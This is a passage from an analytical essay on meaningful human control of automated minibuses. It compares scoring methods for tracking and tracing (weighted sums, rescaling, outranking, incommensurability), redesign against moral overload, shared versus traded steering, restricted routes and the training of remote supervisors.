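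Assessors need to know whom to consider before they can find the best-placed person. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, maps the system and those around it but does not score them. The technology, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. Around them are the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the system's surroundings. Government, regulators and society are furthest out. Calvert also distinguishes two ways control can improve over time. Users and learning systems improve through experience, and people further from the centre make deliberate changes, such as a software update or a new training course. Either kind of change can make a score outdated.

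One of Calvert's principles is redundancy, meaning a backup in case part of the system fails. He notes that the theory of meaningful human control has not included it so far. Redundancy doesn't raise a design's score in the cascade either, because a second suitable person adds nothing to the highest rating. A company with one such engineer scores as well as a company with five, even though its score would fall if that engineer resigned.

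Calvert excludes the technical side of tracking from his framework, and he writes that work on measuring meaningful human control is ongoing and depends heavily on the domain.

### Scoring a car against several people's reasons

The closest thing to a working score for tracking comes from simulated driving. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, the speed limit is 30 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic. Three people have reasons that bear on what the car should do. A policymaker wants it to stay in its lane, its driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable.

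The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. Suryana and colleagues score how well the car's behaviour fits each person's reasons at every moment, from 0 to 1. They average each person's scores over the drive, multiply each average by that person's weight and add the results.

With equal weights, the small-gap overtake ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Suryana and colleagues present this result to make the tension explicit, and they do not endorse breaking the law. They also found that small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path ranked first.

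The method is meant to respect the cyclist's reasons, so it is odd that it favours the smallest gap. Averaging may partly explain this. If a close pass cuts the cyclist's score from 1 to 0.2 for one second of a 20-second drive, the average is still 0.96. The safety formula also limits the penalty, since even a distance of zero would score 0.2 with the 8-metre threshold that the team used in a companion study. A planner can exclude collisions separately, but a frightening near miss lowers the cyclist's average only slightly, and the driver's saved time can outweigh that loss.

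To stop anybody from being ignored, Suryana and colleagues multiply the total by a balance factor. It is 1 when all three people have equal weight, less than 0.5 when the driver has 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, and 0 when somebody has no weight at all. Because the factor depends only on the weights, any given set of weights multiplies all four paths by the same number, so the factor cannot change which path scores highest. It discourages designers from leaving the cyclist out of the calculation, but it doesn't penalize a path for treating the cyclist badly.

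*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), the companion study, uses a threshold for each person instead. If anybody's score drops below 0.7, the car has to plan a new path. In the simulation, an ordinary controller followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds. With the threshold in place, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

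The new path crossed into the oncoming lane, which temporarily lowered the policymaker's score, and the close pass lowered the cyclist's. So one person's low score can trigger a new plan even if that plan gives someone else a low score. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values. The exact formula matters too. On their figures, the car could be almost 1.8 metres over the centre line before the policymaker's score fell below 0.7, whereas a police officer might treat any crossing as an offence.

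Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, concludes from simulator experiments that driving data capture some aspects of tracking, but that researchers cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone. George and colleagues therefore have good reason to combine driving data with questionnaires and drivers' own comments. A city comparing minibuses would have to weigh a tracking score based largely on tests against a tracing score based largely on examining people.

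### The weighted sum

Suppose the city has its scores: 4 for tracking and 9 for tracing for manual driving with warnings, 7 and 4 for supervised automation, and 9 and 2 for driverless operation everywhere. Let *w* be the weight on tracking, between 0 and 1, so that tracing gets 1 − *w*. The totals are:

- Manual driving: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*
- Supervised automation: 7*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 3*w*
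- Driverless operation: 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*

| Weight on tracking | Manual | Supervised | Driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 0.55 | 6.25 | 5.65 | 5.85 |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 5.80 | 6.20 |
| 0.70 | 5.50 | 6.10 | 6.90 |

Manual driving and driverless operation tie when 9 − 5*w* = 2 + 7*w*, which gives *w* = 7/12, or about 0.58. The city keeps a human driver in every minibus if the weight is below that value and removes them all if it is above. Two councillors who set the weight at 0.55 and 0.60 would therefore run completely different bus services, even though they hardly disagree about values.

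Supervised automation doesn't have the highest score at any weight, even though neither of the other designs dominates it. Between weights of 1/2 and 5/8, where the two conditions count about equally, it scores lowest. On a graph with tracking on the horizontal axis and tracing on the vertical axis, a straight line from manual driving to driverless operation passes through 4.8 for tracing where tracking is 7. Supervised automation has only 4 for tracing there, so it lies below the line, and a design below such a line never has the highest weighted sum. If the assessors had given it 5 for tracing, it would have scored highest for weights between about 0.57 and 0.60.

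Adding the scores also assumes, implausibly, that a point of tracing is worth the same to a design that has 9 as to a design that has 2. When hardly anybody understands a vehicle, a little more understanding is probably worth more than it would be in a company full of experts. The city could account for this by multiplying the scores, using tracking^*w* × tracing^(1 − *w*). A very low score then lowers the total much more, and a zero on either condition makes it zero. Under this rule, supervised automation scores highest for weights between about 0.59 and 0.73. The underlying scores are the same as before, so choosing between adding and multiplying is itself a moral decision, and an analyst can easily make it without anybody on the council noticing.

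### What a weight means

Many analysts rescale the scores before adding them, so that the worst design on each criterion gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Design | Tracking, rescaled | Tracing, rescaled | Total at *w* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Supervised | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Driverless | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

Rescaling the scores changes the winning design from manual driving to driverless operation, even though the minibuses and the weight of 0.55 stay the same.

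The designs differ by 5 points on tracking and by 7 on tracing. Rescaling turns both differences into 1, so each original point of tracing counts for less relative to tracking. To keep its original judgement, the city would have to convert the weight to 5*w*/(5*w* + 7(1 − *w*)). This changes 0.55 to about 0.47, and manual driving again scores higher.

The statement "tracking is 55 per cent of what matters" has no definite meaning until somebody defines the scales. A better question is whether the council would rather raise tracking from 4 to 9 or tracing from 2 to 9. Analysts call this swing weighting because it compares the swing from the worst available level to the best on each criterion.

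Rescaling also allows a design that nobody would choose to change the winner. Suppose an official adds the city's present buses to the table for comparison, with 1 for tracking and 9 for tracing. Manual driving with warnings dominates them, but their low score widens the range on tracking, so manual driving now gets 3/8 there instead of 0. With a weight of 0.55 on tracking, its total rises to 0.66 while driverless operation stays at 0.55, so manual driving wins again. A supplier who understood this could enter a hopeless design in the tender to help a better one.

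The city can prevent this by tying the scale to fixed descriptions, as it did for its minimum levels, but it still has to decide whether the steps are equal. If the step from 8 to 9 for tracing turned out to be trivial and manual driving deserved only an 8, driverless operation would win by 5.85 to 5.80 at a tracking weight of 0.55. The cascade is less exposed to this problem because it considers only which scores are higher or lower, not the size of the steps between them. But it assumes that a 2 for understanding the system is as bad as a 2 for understanding one's responsibility.

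### Asking people for weights

Someone has to set the weights, and Winkler's *Value Sensitive Design and Agile Development* reviews several ways to do it. In the Best Worst Method, which van de Kaa and colleagues applied to values in 2020, experts pick the most and the least important value. They then compare the other values with these two on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and a calculation turns the comparisons into weights.

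With only two criteria, a single comparison determines the weights. If the experts call tracking and tracing equally important, *w* is 1/2 and manual driving ranks first on the original scores. If they rate tracking at 2, the next number on the scale, *w* is 2/3 and driverless operation ranks first. The scale has no number between 1 and 2, so the experts cannot express a weight between 1/2 and 2/3, the range in which the top-ranked design changes.

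Asking the public is easier but may be worse. Winkler had 264 people rate the importance of 48 values for a navigation app on a scale from 1 to 7. Reliability, usability, dependability, simplicity and efficiency all averaged above 6. Health, human well-being, dignity and justice averaged below the midpoint of 4, so Winkler counted them as unimportant. He concluded that simply letting stakeholders rate values cannot be an appropriate method.

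The participants were recruited through a business university's mailing list, which may explain why they favoured efficiency. Many were frustrated because they could not see how a navigation app related to health. Passengers might similarly struggle to see how tracing relates to a minibus. They can see it brake for a child, but they may not think about who understands it until something goes wrong. A low weight for tracing in such a survey would show that people had not connected it with the minibus, rather than that they had considered it and decided it mattered little.

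### Values without a common measure

All these methods assume that a correct weight exists, or at least that people can settle on one. Winkler mentions the criticism that methods such as Best Worst reduce every value to a single value, utility. Some philosophers think this reduction is impossible for certain values.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives a test for whether two options are equally good. If they are, any improvement to one should make it the better choice. Suppose the council cannot say that either manual driving or driverless operation is better, and the manufacturer then raises the driverless minibus's tracking score from 9 to 9.1. The new version is better than the old one, but the council may reasonably be as undecided between it and manual driving as before. In that case the two original designs were not equally good. Raz called such options incommensurable,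 meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because either two totals are equal or one is higher, and the smallest improvement breaks a tie.

Raz took incommensurable options to be incomparable. Ruth Chang disagrees, using the example of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad painter, and we can imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. It is implausible that one small improvement in the series makes comparison with Mozart impossible. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, she argues, even though neither was more creative and they were not exactly equal. She calls them "on a par".

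If the two minibuses are on a par, the council may choose either, and further study of the weights will not show that one was right. The council can still give reasons, for instance that it wants the city to be one where a person answers for each journey. But those reasons express a commitment the council makes in choosing, and an analyst could not have discovered them in advance.

One could reply that the council is merely unsure. There may be a correct weight that it does not know, or the word "better" may be too vague to settle a close case. Raz's test cannot rule this out, since an improvement of 0.1 will also fail to settle the choice for someone who is unsure of the weight. In practice, the dispute matters mainly for deciding when to stop investigating. A council that lacks information should continue, but further investigation would waste its time if the two options are on a par.

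In either case it can use a range of weights instead of a single number. Suppose councillors accept any weight from 0.50 to 0.65. Manual driving scores higher at the lower end and driverless operation at the upper end, so the table shows that the calculation does not rank one above the other. Raising the score of 9 to 9.1 does not change that, which matches the judgement that Raz described.

### Arrow's theorem in engineering design

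A different objection needs no theory of value. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. He proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of votes.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
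- No single voter always gets their way.

The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that Arrow's theorem also applies to engineering design, with criteria in place of voters. The engineer ranks the designs on each criterion and wants to combine these rankings into one. A "dictator" would then be a criterion whose ranking always prevails, however badly a design does on the others.

An engineer can do little with rankings alone, as the minibuses show. Driverless operation ranks first on tracking, supervised automation second and manual driving last, and the order is reversed on tracing. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, every design gets 2 points in total. The rescaled totals produced a winner, but they broke the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on those two, because adding the present buses reversed the order of manual driving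 and driverless operation.

Franssen did not think it was enough for engineers to have measurements as well as rankings. A minibus's stopping distance can be measured precisely in metres, but the measurement does not show how much better 10 metres is than 12, or how that improvement compares with the benefit of a better-trained supervisor.

Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer replied in 2014 that the debate had treated two tasks as one, combining people's preferences and combining measures of performance. Whether an impossibility like Arrow's arises for design criteria depends on the information available, including how finely engineers can measure each criterion and whether they can compare scores across criteria. Later work on voting supports this. If only the levels are comparable, so that a 2 on one criterion is as bad as a 2 on another, a rule that ranks designs by their worst score can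 meet conditions like Arrow's. If the steps between scores are also comparable in size, a weighted sum on a fixed scale can meet such conditions.

This is a good answer to the claim that Arrow's theorem makes multi-criteria design irrational. It helps the city less, because the city still has to show how many steps of tracing one step of tracking is worth. Market prices may provide an exchange rate for criteria such as energy use and purchase price. Nobody has established one for tracking and tracing, and Raz's argument gives a reason to doubt that anybody could.

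### Outranking and vetoes

From the 1960s onwards, the French mathematician Bernard Roy developed ELECTRE, a family of methods that limit how far one criterion can compensate for another. The analyst compares designs in pairs instead of adding scores. One design outranks another if the criteria on which it does at least as well carry enough weight, and if it does not do worse on any criterion by more than a set amount, known as the veto threshold.

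Suppose tracking has a weight of 0.55, a design needs more than half the weight in its favour, and a shortfall of more than 4 points triggers a veto. Only claims supported by tracking can then succeed:

| Claim | Weight in favour | Shortfall on tracing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless outranks manual | 0.55 | 7 | Vetoed |
| Supervised outranks manual | 0.55 | 5 | Vetoed |
| Driverless outranks supervised | 0.55 | 2 | Holds |

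The reverse claims fail because they have only 0.45 of the weight in their favour. Driverless operation outranks supervised automation, and neither is comparable with manual driving. The city can set supervised automation aside, but the method doesn't rank the two extreme designs, driverless operation and manual driving. This makes the decision harder for a council that has to sign a contract, but it is a fair description of the conflict, which was not visible in the weighted sum's difference of 0.4 points.

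Someone also has to choose the size of the veto. If only a shortfall of more than 5 triggered it, supervised automation would outrank manual driving, and driverless operation would outrank supervised automation but still not manual driving. Outranking therefore does not always produce a ranking from best to worst.

A veto cannot replace a minimum level either, because its effect depends on which rival a design is compared with. Driverless operation scores only 2 for tracing, so a veto would count against it in a comparison with manual driving but not with supervised automation, which is also weak on tracing. If a 2 means that nobody has meaningful control of the minibus, the city should reject driverless operation whatever the alternatives. A veto is more useful for comparing designs that meet both minimums, where it prevents the city from giving up a lot of tracing for a small gain in tracking.

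Stakeholders' objections can rule out a design, just as a failed criterion can. Winkler mentions a method called value dams and flows, in which designers drop options that stakeholders object to and favour features that they like. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, criticise it for adding up people's responses without allowing for differences in power or for ethically relevant differences between groups. In a survey about minibuses, passengers might outnumber cyclists even if cyclists faced most of the danger. A city that used this method would need to let a small group block a design if it bears an unusually large share of the risk.

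### Using scores without trusting the total

A council can work backwards from its choice of design to the weights that choice implies. If it has chosen driverless operation, it has treated a point of tracking on the original scales as worth at least 1.4 points of tracing, since 7/12 divided by 5/12 is 1.4. Councillors who had never thought about weights can ask whether they agree with that, and critics can ask them to defend it. Suryana and colleagues propose using the same method to work out which priorities would explain the path an automated car took. They suggest that regulators could use their framework when approving vehicles, without access to the manufacturer's source code.

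Scores can also show which disagreements affect the choice of design. If a bus company gives tracking a weight of 0.30 and a pedestrians' group gives it 0.50, both would choose manual driving, so they don't need to agree on the weight before the city signs the contract. If the weights were 0.50 and 0.65, they would choose different designs and would need to settle the disagreement, though they might do better to argue about the two kinds of bus service directly.

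Herrmann and colleagues want designers to make values comparable so that stakeholders can find conflicts and negotiate over them. They also want designers to record which values they put first and what they gave up, so that people can revise these decisions after the system is in use. A dated table of scores suits this purpose well because the city can see which entry is now wrong if the manufacturer changes the software or the one engineer who understood the minibus leaves.

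The separate entries also show designers where effort would be wasted. The dual-mode vehicle scored 5, 4, 2 and 2 on the cascade. Neither more human involvement nor better technical training alone would raise its total above 2, because the rating for moral responsibility would still cap the score. The total can rise only if someone understands both the vehicle and their own moral responsibility for it.

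## Redesign that meets both requirements

Minimum levels, weights and vetoes all start from a fixed list of designs. With minimums of 6 for tracking and 5 for tracing, the city had to reject all three minibuses on its list. It ought to protect people on the street and make sure that somebody can answer for the minibus, but nothing it could buy let it do both. In *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012) call this kind of situation moral overload and argue that engineers can sometimes end it by creating a new option.

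### Changing what is possible

TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Dilemma of Moral Overload* defines a moral dilemma by three statements: a person ought to do A, ought to do B, and cannot do both. The third statement describes the world rather than a duty, so it may stop being true when somebody builds something new.

People usually respond to a dilemma by deciding which duty matters more. Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that this is sometimes the only option, but the duty people set aside still leaves what philosophers call moral residue. *What Do We Have to Lose?* connects this residue with the distress people feel when they leave a duty unfulfilled. For van den Hoven and colleagues, it also creates a second-order duty to reshape the world so that people can meet all their obligations. Engineers in particular should try to prevent situations in which every choice is a moral compromise.

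A Dutch sea defence shows how redesign can ease a conflict between two requirements. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close the Eastern Scheldt estuary with a dam. The dam would have protected people living near the estuary but ruined a tidal habitat and the shellfish trade that depended on it. Engineers instead built a barrier whose gates stay open in normal weather and close in a storm. This greatly reduced the conflict between safety and nature, partly because the government paid far more than a dam would have cost. The barrier still weakens the tide, so the tidal flats behind it are slowly eroding.

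The city's problem has the same structure. Let *F* be the set of available designs and *A* the set of acceptable ones, which meet both minimums. The city is overloaded because no design belongs to both sets. Lowering a minimum would enlarge *A*, whereas innovation enlarges *F*.

*Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* restricts the use of innovation to values that conflict because of current technical limits, since innovation can't remove a logical contradiction.

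A duty to innovate also doesn't settle which bus a city should run now. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that many dilemmas result from earlier bad decisions, such as governments' cuts to healthcare budgets before the pandemic. The second-order duty is therefore most useful before the city issues its tender, when it can still ask manufacturers for something they do not yet sell. Later, the duty can become an excuse, but a company that promises better supervision in two years still has to justify the minibus it wants to run now.

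### Whether automation and control can rise together

In 2020, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman put automation and human control on separate axes, so that a system can be high on both. He rejected the common view that people lose control over every task that a machine takes on. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can override the settings.

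Thomas Sheridan was more doubtful in 1995, when he asked whether a system is non-automatic to precisely the degree that it is human-centred (cited in De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*).

The camera is an easy case for Shneiderman because the photographer has time to look at the preview and take another picture, and a bad picture harms nobody. A driver whose car brakes too late cannot try again. High automation and high control are compatible in principle, but how fully a designer can achieve both depends on how much time people have and whether they can undo a mistake.

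*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* also calls the choice between automation and human control a false one. Shneiderman is mainly concerned with the user, but this paper counts designers and policymakers as possible controllers too. On that view, a minibus without a steering wheel can still do well on tracing.

### A fourth minibus

Suppose a manufacturer now offers the city a driverless minibus service restricted to a few streets, partly in dedicated lanes. Trained supervisors oversee the minibuses from a control room. They help when a minibus is stuck and can take it out of service, but they do not confirm emergency stops, because waiting for confirmation would delay the braking.

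The city's assessors give this design 8 for tracking and 6 for tracing. It scores one point lower on tracking than driverless operation on all streets because it does not respond to the needs of people who want to travel on other streets. It scores 4 points higher on tracing because the supervisors can get to know a few streets well and have learned what they will be accountable for.

| Design | Tracking | Tracing | Total with weight *w* on tracking |
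|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving with warnings | 4 | 9 | 9 − 5*w* |
| Supervised automation | 7 | 4 | 4 + 3*w* |
| Driverless operation everywhere | 9 | 2 | 2 + 7*w* |
| Driverless service on restricted routes | 8 | 6 | 6 + 2*w* |

The new design is the only one that meets both minimums, so a city that keeps its minimums can choose it without setting any weights. It also dominates supervised automation.

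A city that used only weights would often reach the same choice. The new design beats manual driving when 6 + 2*w* > 9 − 5*w*, or *w* > 3/7. It beats driverless operation everywhere when 6 + 2*w* > 2 + 7*w*, or *w* < 4/5. It has the highest total for weights between about 0.43 and 0.80, so the two councillors who set the weight at 0.55 and 0.60 now agree. If the city multiplied the scores instead of adding them, the range would be about 0.37 to 0.90, so the choice between adding and multiplying also matters less.

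The redesign reduces the conflict between the two requirements but does not remove it. Manual driving is still best on tracing and driverless operation everywhere is still best on tracking, so the new design dominates neither. A councillor who gives tracing more than four-sevenths of the weight will still prefer manual driving. If supervised automation can serve every street and the city also counts coverage, the new design no longer dominates supervised automation.

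### Four properties to design for

To build a design that scores 8 and 6, engineers need methods that improve tracking or tracing without damaging the other. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derive four properties from the two conditions, giving engineers more specific targets.

| Property | What it requires | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | People define where the system can operate and where it ought to, and the system stays within those limits | Tracking and tracing |
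| Shared representations | People and the system have compatible models of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | Tracking, and the technical part of tracing |
| Ability and authority | The people responsible for the system can actually influence it | Tracking, and fairness in holding people responsible |
| Links to responsible people | Each action leads back to decisions by people who knew they were responsible | Tracing |

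The moral operational design domain adds a moral limit to the usual technical one. For example, a hammer can injure somebody but ought not to be used for that. Similarly, a minibus may be able to pass a school at 50 km/h when children are leaving, but it ought to go more slowly.

For ability and authority, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from Frank Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

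People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Drivers who are allowed to take the wheel at any moment but have lost track of the traffic have more authority than ability.

The links to responsible people should let anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system know at the time that they are responsible for it, and should let investigators find that decision afterwards. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may require more than the original tracing condition. They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control, and they do not say how much of each is enough.

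### Steering together

A driver and an automated car can divide the work in two ways. Under traded control they take turns, so the driver watches while the car steers, and sometimes takes over from it. Under shared control they do the same task at the same time. In haptic shared control, the car pushes the steering wheel towards its planned path, and the driver can follow the push or resist it. Drivers can feel what the car is about to do, which helps with shared representations, and their hands are already on the wheel if they need to correct it.

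George and colleagues compared shared and traded control in a driving simulator. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers at Delft University of Technology. They wore a virtual-reality headset and steered along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles while others came towards them. Each participant drove once by hand, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. Under traded control, the automation gave up the steering as soon as the driver applied more than a small force to the wheel. It gradually resumed steering after the force had stayed below that level for more than a second.

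In every automated drive, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist. The car would have hit the motorcycle if the driver had done nothing. Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster under shared control. The minimum time to collision, which is how close in time the car came to hitting the motorcycle, was also about a third of a standard deviation longer.

The difference in time to collision is smaller than the difference in reaction times, but more trustworthy. Under shared control, George and colleagues counted a driver as reacting when the driver's force began to conflict with the automation's, but under traded control they used the moment when authority passed to the driver. Some of the difference in reaction times may therefore come from how they measured them. Time to collision depends only on the movements of the two vehicles. Since tracking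 covers the driver and the car together, a longer time to collision means that the pair responded better to the motorcyclist's safety.

Drivers also felt that they had more control, understood the car better and worked with it more closely under shared control than under traded control, though George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Drivers rated their responsibility as high in both modes, with no significant difference. Their comments suggest that either mode can weaken the sense of responsibility. One participant felt less responsible when shared control forced the car into certain moves, and another when traded control left them with nothing to do.

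### Feeling in control

George and colleagues found that slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what they expected. Drivers who felt in control may have relaxed and reacted late. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But their statistical model accounts for the difference between the modes, so this relaxation could still explain the pattern among drives in the same mode. The researchers also suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like control.

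On either explanation, manufacturers should not tune a car to maximize its drivers' feeling of control, because this might select for late reactions. Drivers can also feel that a car understands them when it is not tracking their reasons. Participants rated the car's understanding of them higher when their steering conflicted less with the automation's, although the automation followed a pre-recorded path and could not adapt to them.

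The experiment has several limits. The data supported only one of the 15 links that George and colleagues had predicted between drivers' behaviour and their ratings. Participants could not brake or accelerate, and nobody was in real danger. The experiment also could not show whether shared control solves the monitoring problem, because the researchers had warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, and every automated drive included a failure. The nine drives took about 14 minutes in total, whereas a driver on a real road may go months without a failure and stop expecting one.

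### The case for taking turns

For ten years, de Winter and colleagues have debated shared and traded control in front of their students. Abbink defends shared control, de Winter defends traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground. Abbink's evidence includes a 2008 simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed over the steering drove off it.

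De Winter replies that such failures are rare, and that people who stay involved can still make mistakes. The benefits of shared steering in ordinary driving are small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may have offset some of the safety gain. If a driver wants to change lanes while the automation is keeping to the current one, the two push against each other. Drivers who find this annoying may turn the system off.

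De Winter's best evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The automation either steered around a pedestrian or, to represent a fault, steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumes that real automation would steer correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and uses the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies. He estimates 10 if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares control and pushes hard, and 228 if it shares control and pushes gently. Many of the extra collisions happen because the driver fails to steer clear even when the automation is pushing the right way.

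The 99 per cent is an assumption, and an emergency lasts only a moment, so these figures are of little use for judging how well a driver supervises a car for two hours. They are still a good reason not to require a driver's help in an emergency that the automation handles better. But they concern only tracking, and somebody still has to answer for the 10 remaining collisions.

Abbink agrees that traded control is the best solution once the automation is reliable enough for car companies to take responsibility while it is driving. As long as drivers are responsible, he thinks they should share control with the automation. This follows from the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility, because drivers who have not been steering may be unable to intervene when needed, and others will still blame them for failing to do so.

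Petermeijer thinks the choice between shared and traded control should depend on the surroundings. In a simple environment the car can alert the driver early, so traded control, in which the two take turns, is reasonably safe. Mercedes-Benz's 2021 system, for example, worked on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and could give drivers ten seconds' notice. Where the car is less able to predict its own limits, shared control lets a driver who is already steering correct it at once. He expects that even shared control would have to give way to manual driving in the most complex places, such as a city centre with mixed traffic. He presents this as a hypothesis and expects traded control to suit more situations as automation improves. He also warns that there is little evidence for Abbink's claim that shared control keeps drivers mentally engaged, and that they could keep their hands on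 the wheel while thinking about something else.

Shared control makes the driver's task easier, but the driver still has to do it. Drivers who have to keep steering cannot work, read or rest, so they gain safety but lose the time that automation was meant to give them. The fourth minibus cannot use this method because nobody on board is driving.

### Autonomy that varies with the situation

How much a system does on its own can also depend on what it has to decide. In 2024, Ruben Verhagen and colleagues studied firefighting robots that make ordinary decisions themselves and pass morally sensitive ones to a human partner. A robot might choose its own way down a corridor, for example, but ask the human whether to send firefighters into a burning building.

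Verhagen and colleagues recommend testing whether the human really has control by combining people's own accounts with objective measures taken during a simulated rescue. George and colleagues modelled their experiment on this combination but note that the firefighting method assessed only tracing.

Varying the robot's autonomy reserves human attention for the decisions that need it most, so the person is more likely to be able to exercise their authority. But tracking then depends on how well the robot recognises morally sensitive decisions. If it mistakes one for a routine choice, no human will see it. If it refers too many decisions, the human may start approving them out of habit, as users of coding agents do.

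The main drawback of having a supervisor decide is delay. This is acceptable when a minibus's lane is blocked and it can wait at the kerb while the supervisor decides whether it may cross a solid line. But when a child runs into the road, there is no time to wait, so the minibus has to decide to brake on its own, and the people who designed and approved its braking have to answer for that decision.

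### Restricted routes and separate lanes

Restricting where a system operates can improve both tracking and tracing, because the system has fewer situations to handle and people have fewer to understand. Suppose a supervisor needs 15 minutes of practice to learn how the minibus behaves at one junction. Forty junctions would take 10 hours, while 4,000 would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. This is the main reason the fourth design scores much higher on tracing than driverless operation everywhere.

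Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the engineer and historian David Mindell that designers should give up the ideal of full autonomy and look at how real systems work in particular settings. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that clever changes to the surroundings, such as a separate lane for cyclists, could achieve a great deal without better AI.

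Engineers can enforce the limits of the domain with methods such as geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, and envelope protection, which comes from aircraft and blocks commands that would take the machine outside its safe limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think moral limits are harder to enforce, because people disagree about them and cannot easily express them as numbers. They want people to still be able to decide when the system should depart from its limits and whether to use it at all. The minibus also needs a safe way to stop when conditions change during a journey. If thick fog comes down, it can pull in and wait for help, but its passengers may be late or stranded.

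Many of the restriction's drawbacks concern mobility. People who live away from the routes get no new service. If the city also withdraws their old buses, some of them will drive or walk along roads that the minibus's scores do not cover, and the danger may move there. A separate lane takes space from somebody and costs money to build. The city should therefore check who the restriction harms, as well as how many injuries it prevents on the routes.

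Restrictions may also weaken over time. Each extra street brings the operating company more passengers but gives the supervisors more to learn. If the company doubles the network without retraining the supervisors, the city can no longer rely on the tracing score of 6, even though the minibus is the same. The city should treat each large extension as a new design and score it again.

### Monitoring attention

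Several car models use a camera to detect when drivers look away from the road, and then warn them. This supports the property of ability and authority, because a driver who looks back at the road regains some of the ability to intervene. De Winter's survey of the research finds that automation can even improve situation awareness if drivers are motivated to stay attentive.

A camera can show where drivers are looking but not whether they understand the car, so monitoring does little to meet the technical part of the tracing requirement. False alarms could lead drivers to ignore the warnings or find ways around them, as some Tesla drivers did by jiggling the steering wheel so that its sensor would register their hands.

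The drawback of this redesign is a loss of privacy. A supervisor in a control room might spend every shift on camera, and the recordings might later be used to blame them for losing concentration in a job that makes concentration difficult. The Uber test car in Tempe had a camera facing the driver, but the company rarely reviewed the recordings, so the camera provided evidence after the crash without helping to prevent it.

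Designers can reduce the loss of privacy. A system that analyses the image inside the vehicle, gives an immediate warning and then deletes the image needs no archive of people's faces. But investigators might want the recording to establish whether the supervisor or the system was at fault, so deleting it makes it harder to trace an action back to a responsible person. As a compromise, the system could keep only the seconds around an incident and let both the supervisor and the investigators see them.

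### Training the supervisors

Airlines rely heavily on traded control, and Abbink attributes its success there to the conditions pilots work in as well as to the autopilot. Airlines select their pilots, train them extensively and put them in pairs. Pilots have checklists and help from air traffic control, and they usually have much more time to respond than drivers do. A city can give some of these advantages to a small group of remote supervisors but not to every motorist, which is a good reason to prefer a control room to a system that relies on passengers or untrained drivers.

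Training can improve both parts of tracing, but the moral part more easily than the technical part. In the simulator study, George and colleagues told participants before they drove that they had to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely. That seems to have been enough to make people feel responsible, even though the automation's failures made their task harder. A company could therefore improve the moral part with a short briefing while leaving its supervisors unable to do what it holds them responsible for. Improving the technical part requires giving supervisors practice with the vehicle's actual failures, including ones that give no warning.

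Remote supervisors also need to repeat their training. In a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues, people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointed straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off course. When they came back one to two years later, they did worse for the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of their practice. Other research suggests that people forget procedures, which consist of separate steps, sooner than continuous skills. Remote supervisors depend largely on procedures, such as taking a minibus out of service or calling an ambulance, and they won't have 15 minutes to practise in an emergency.

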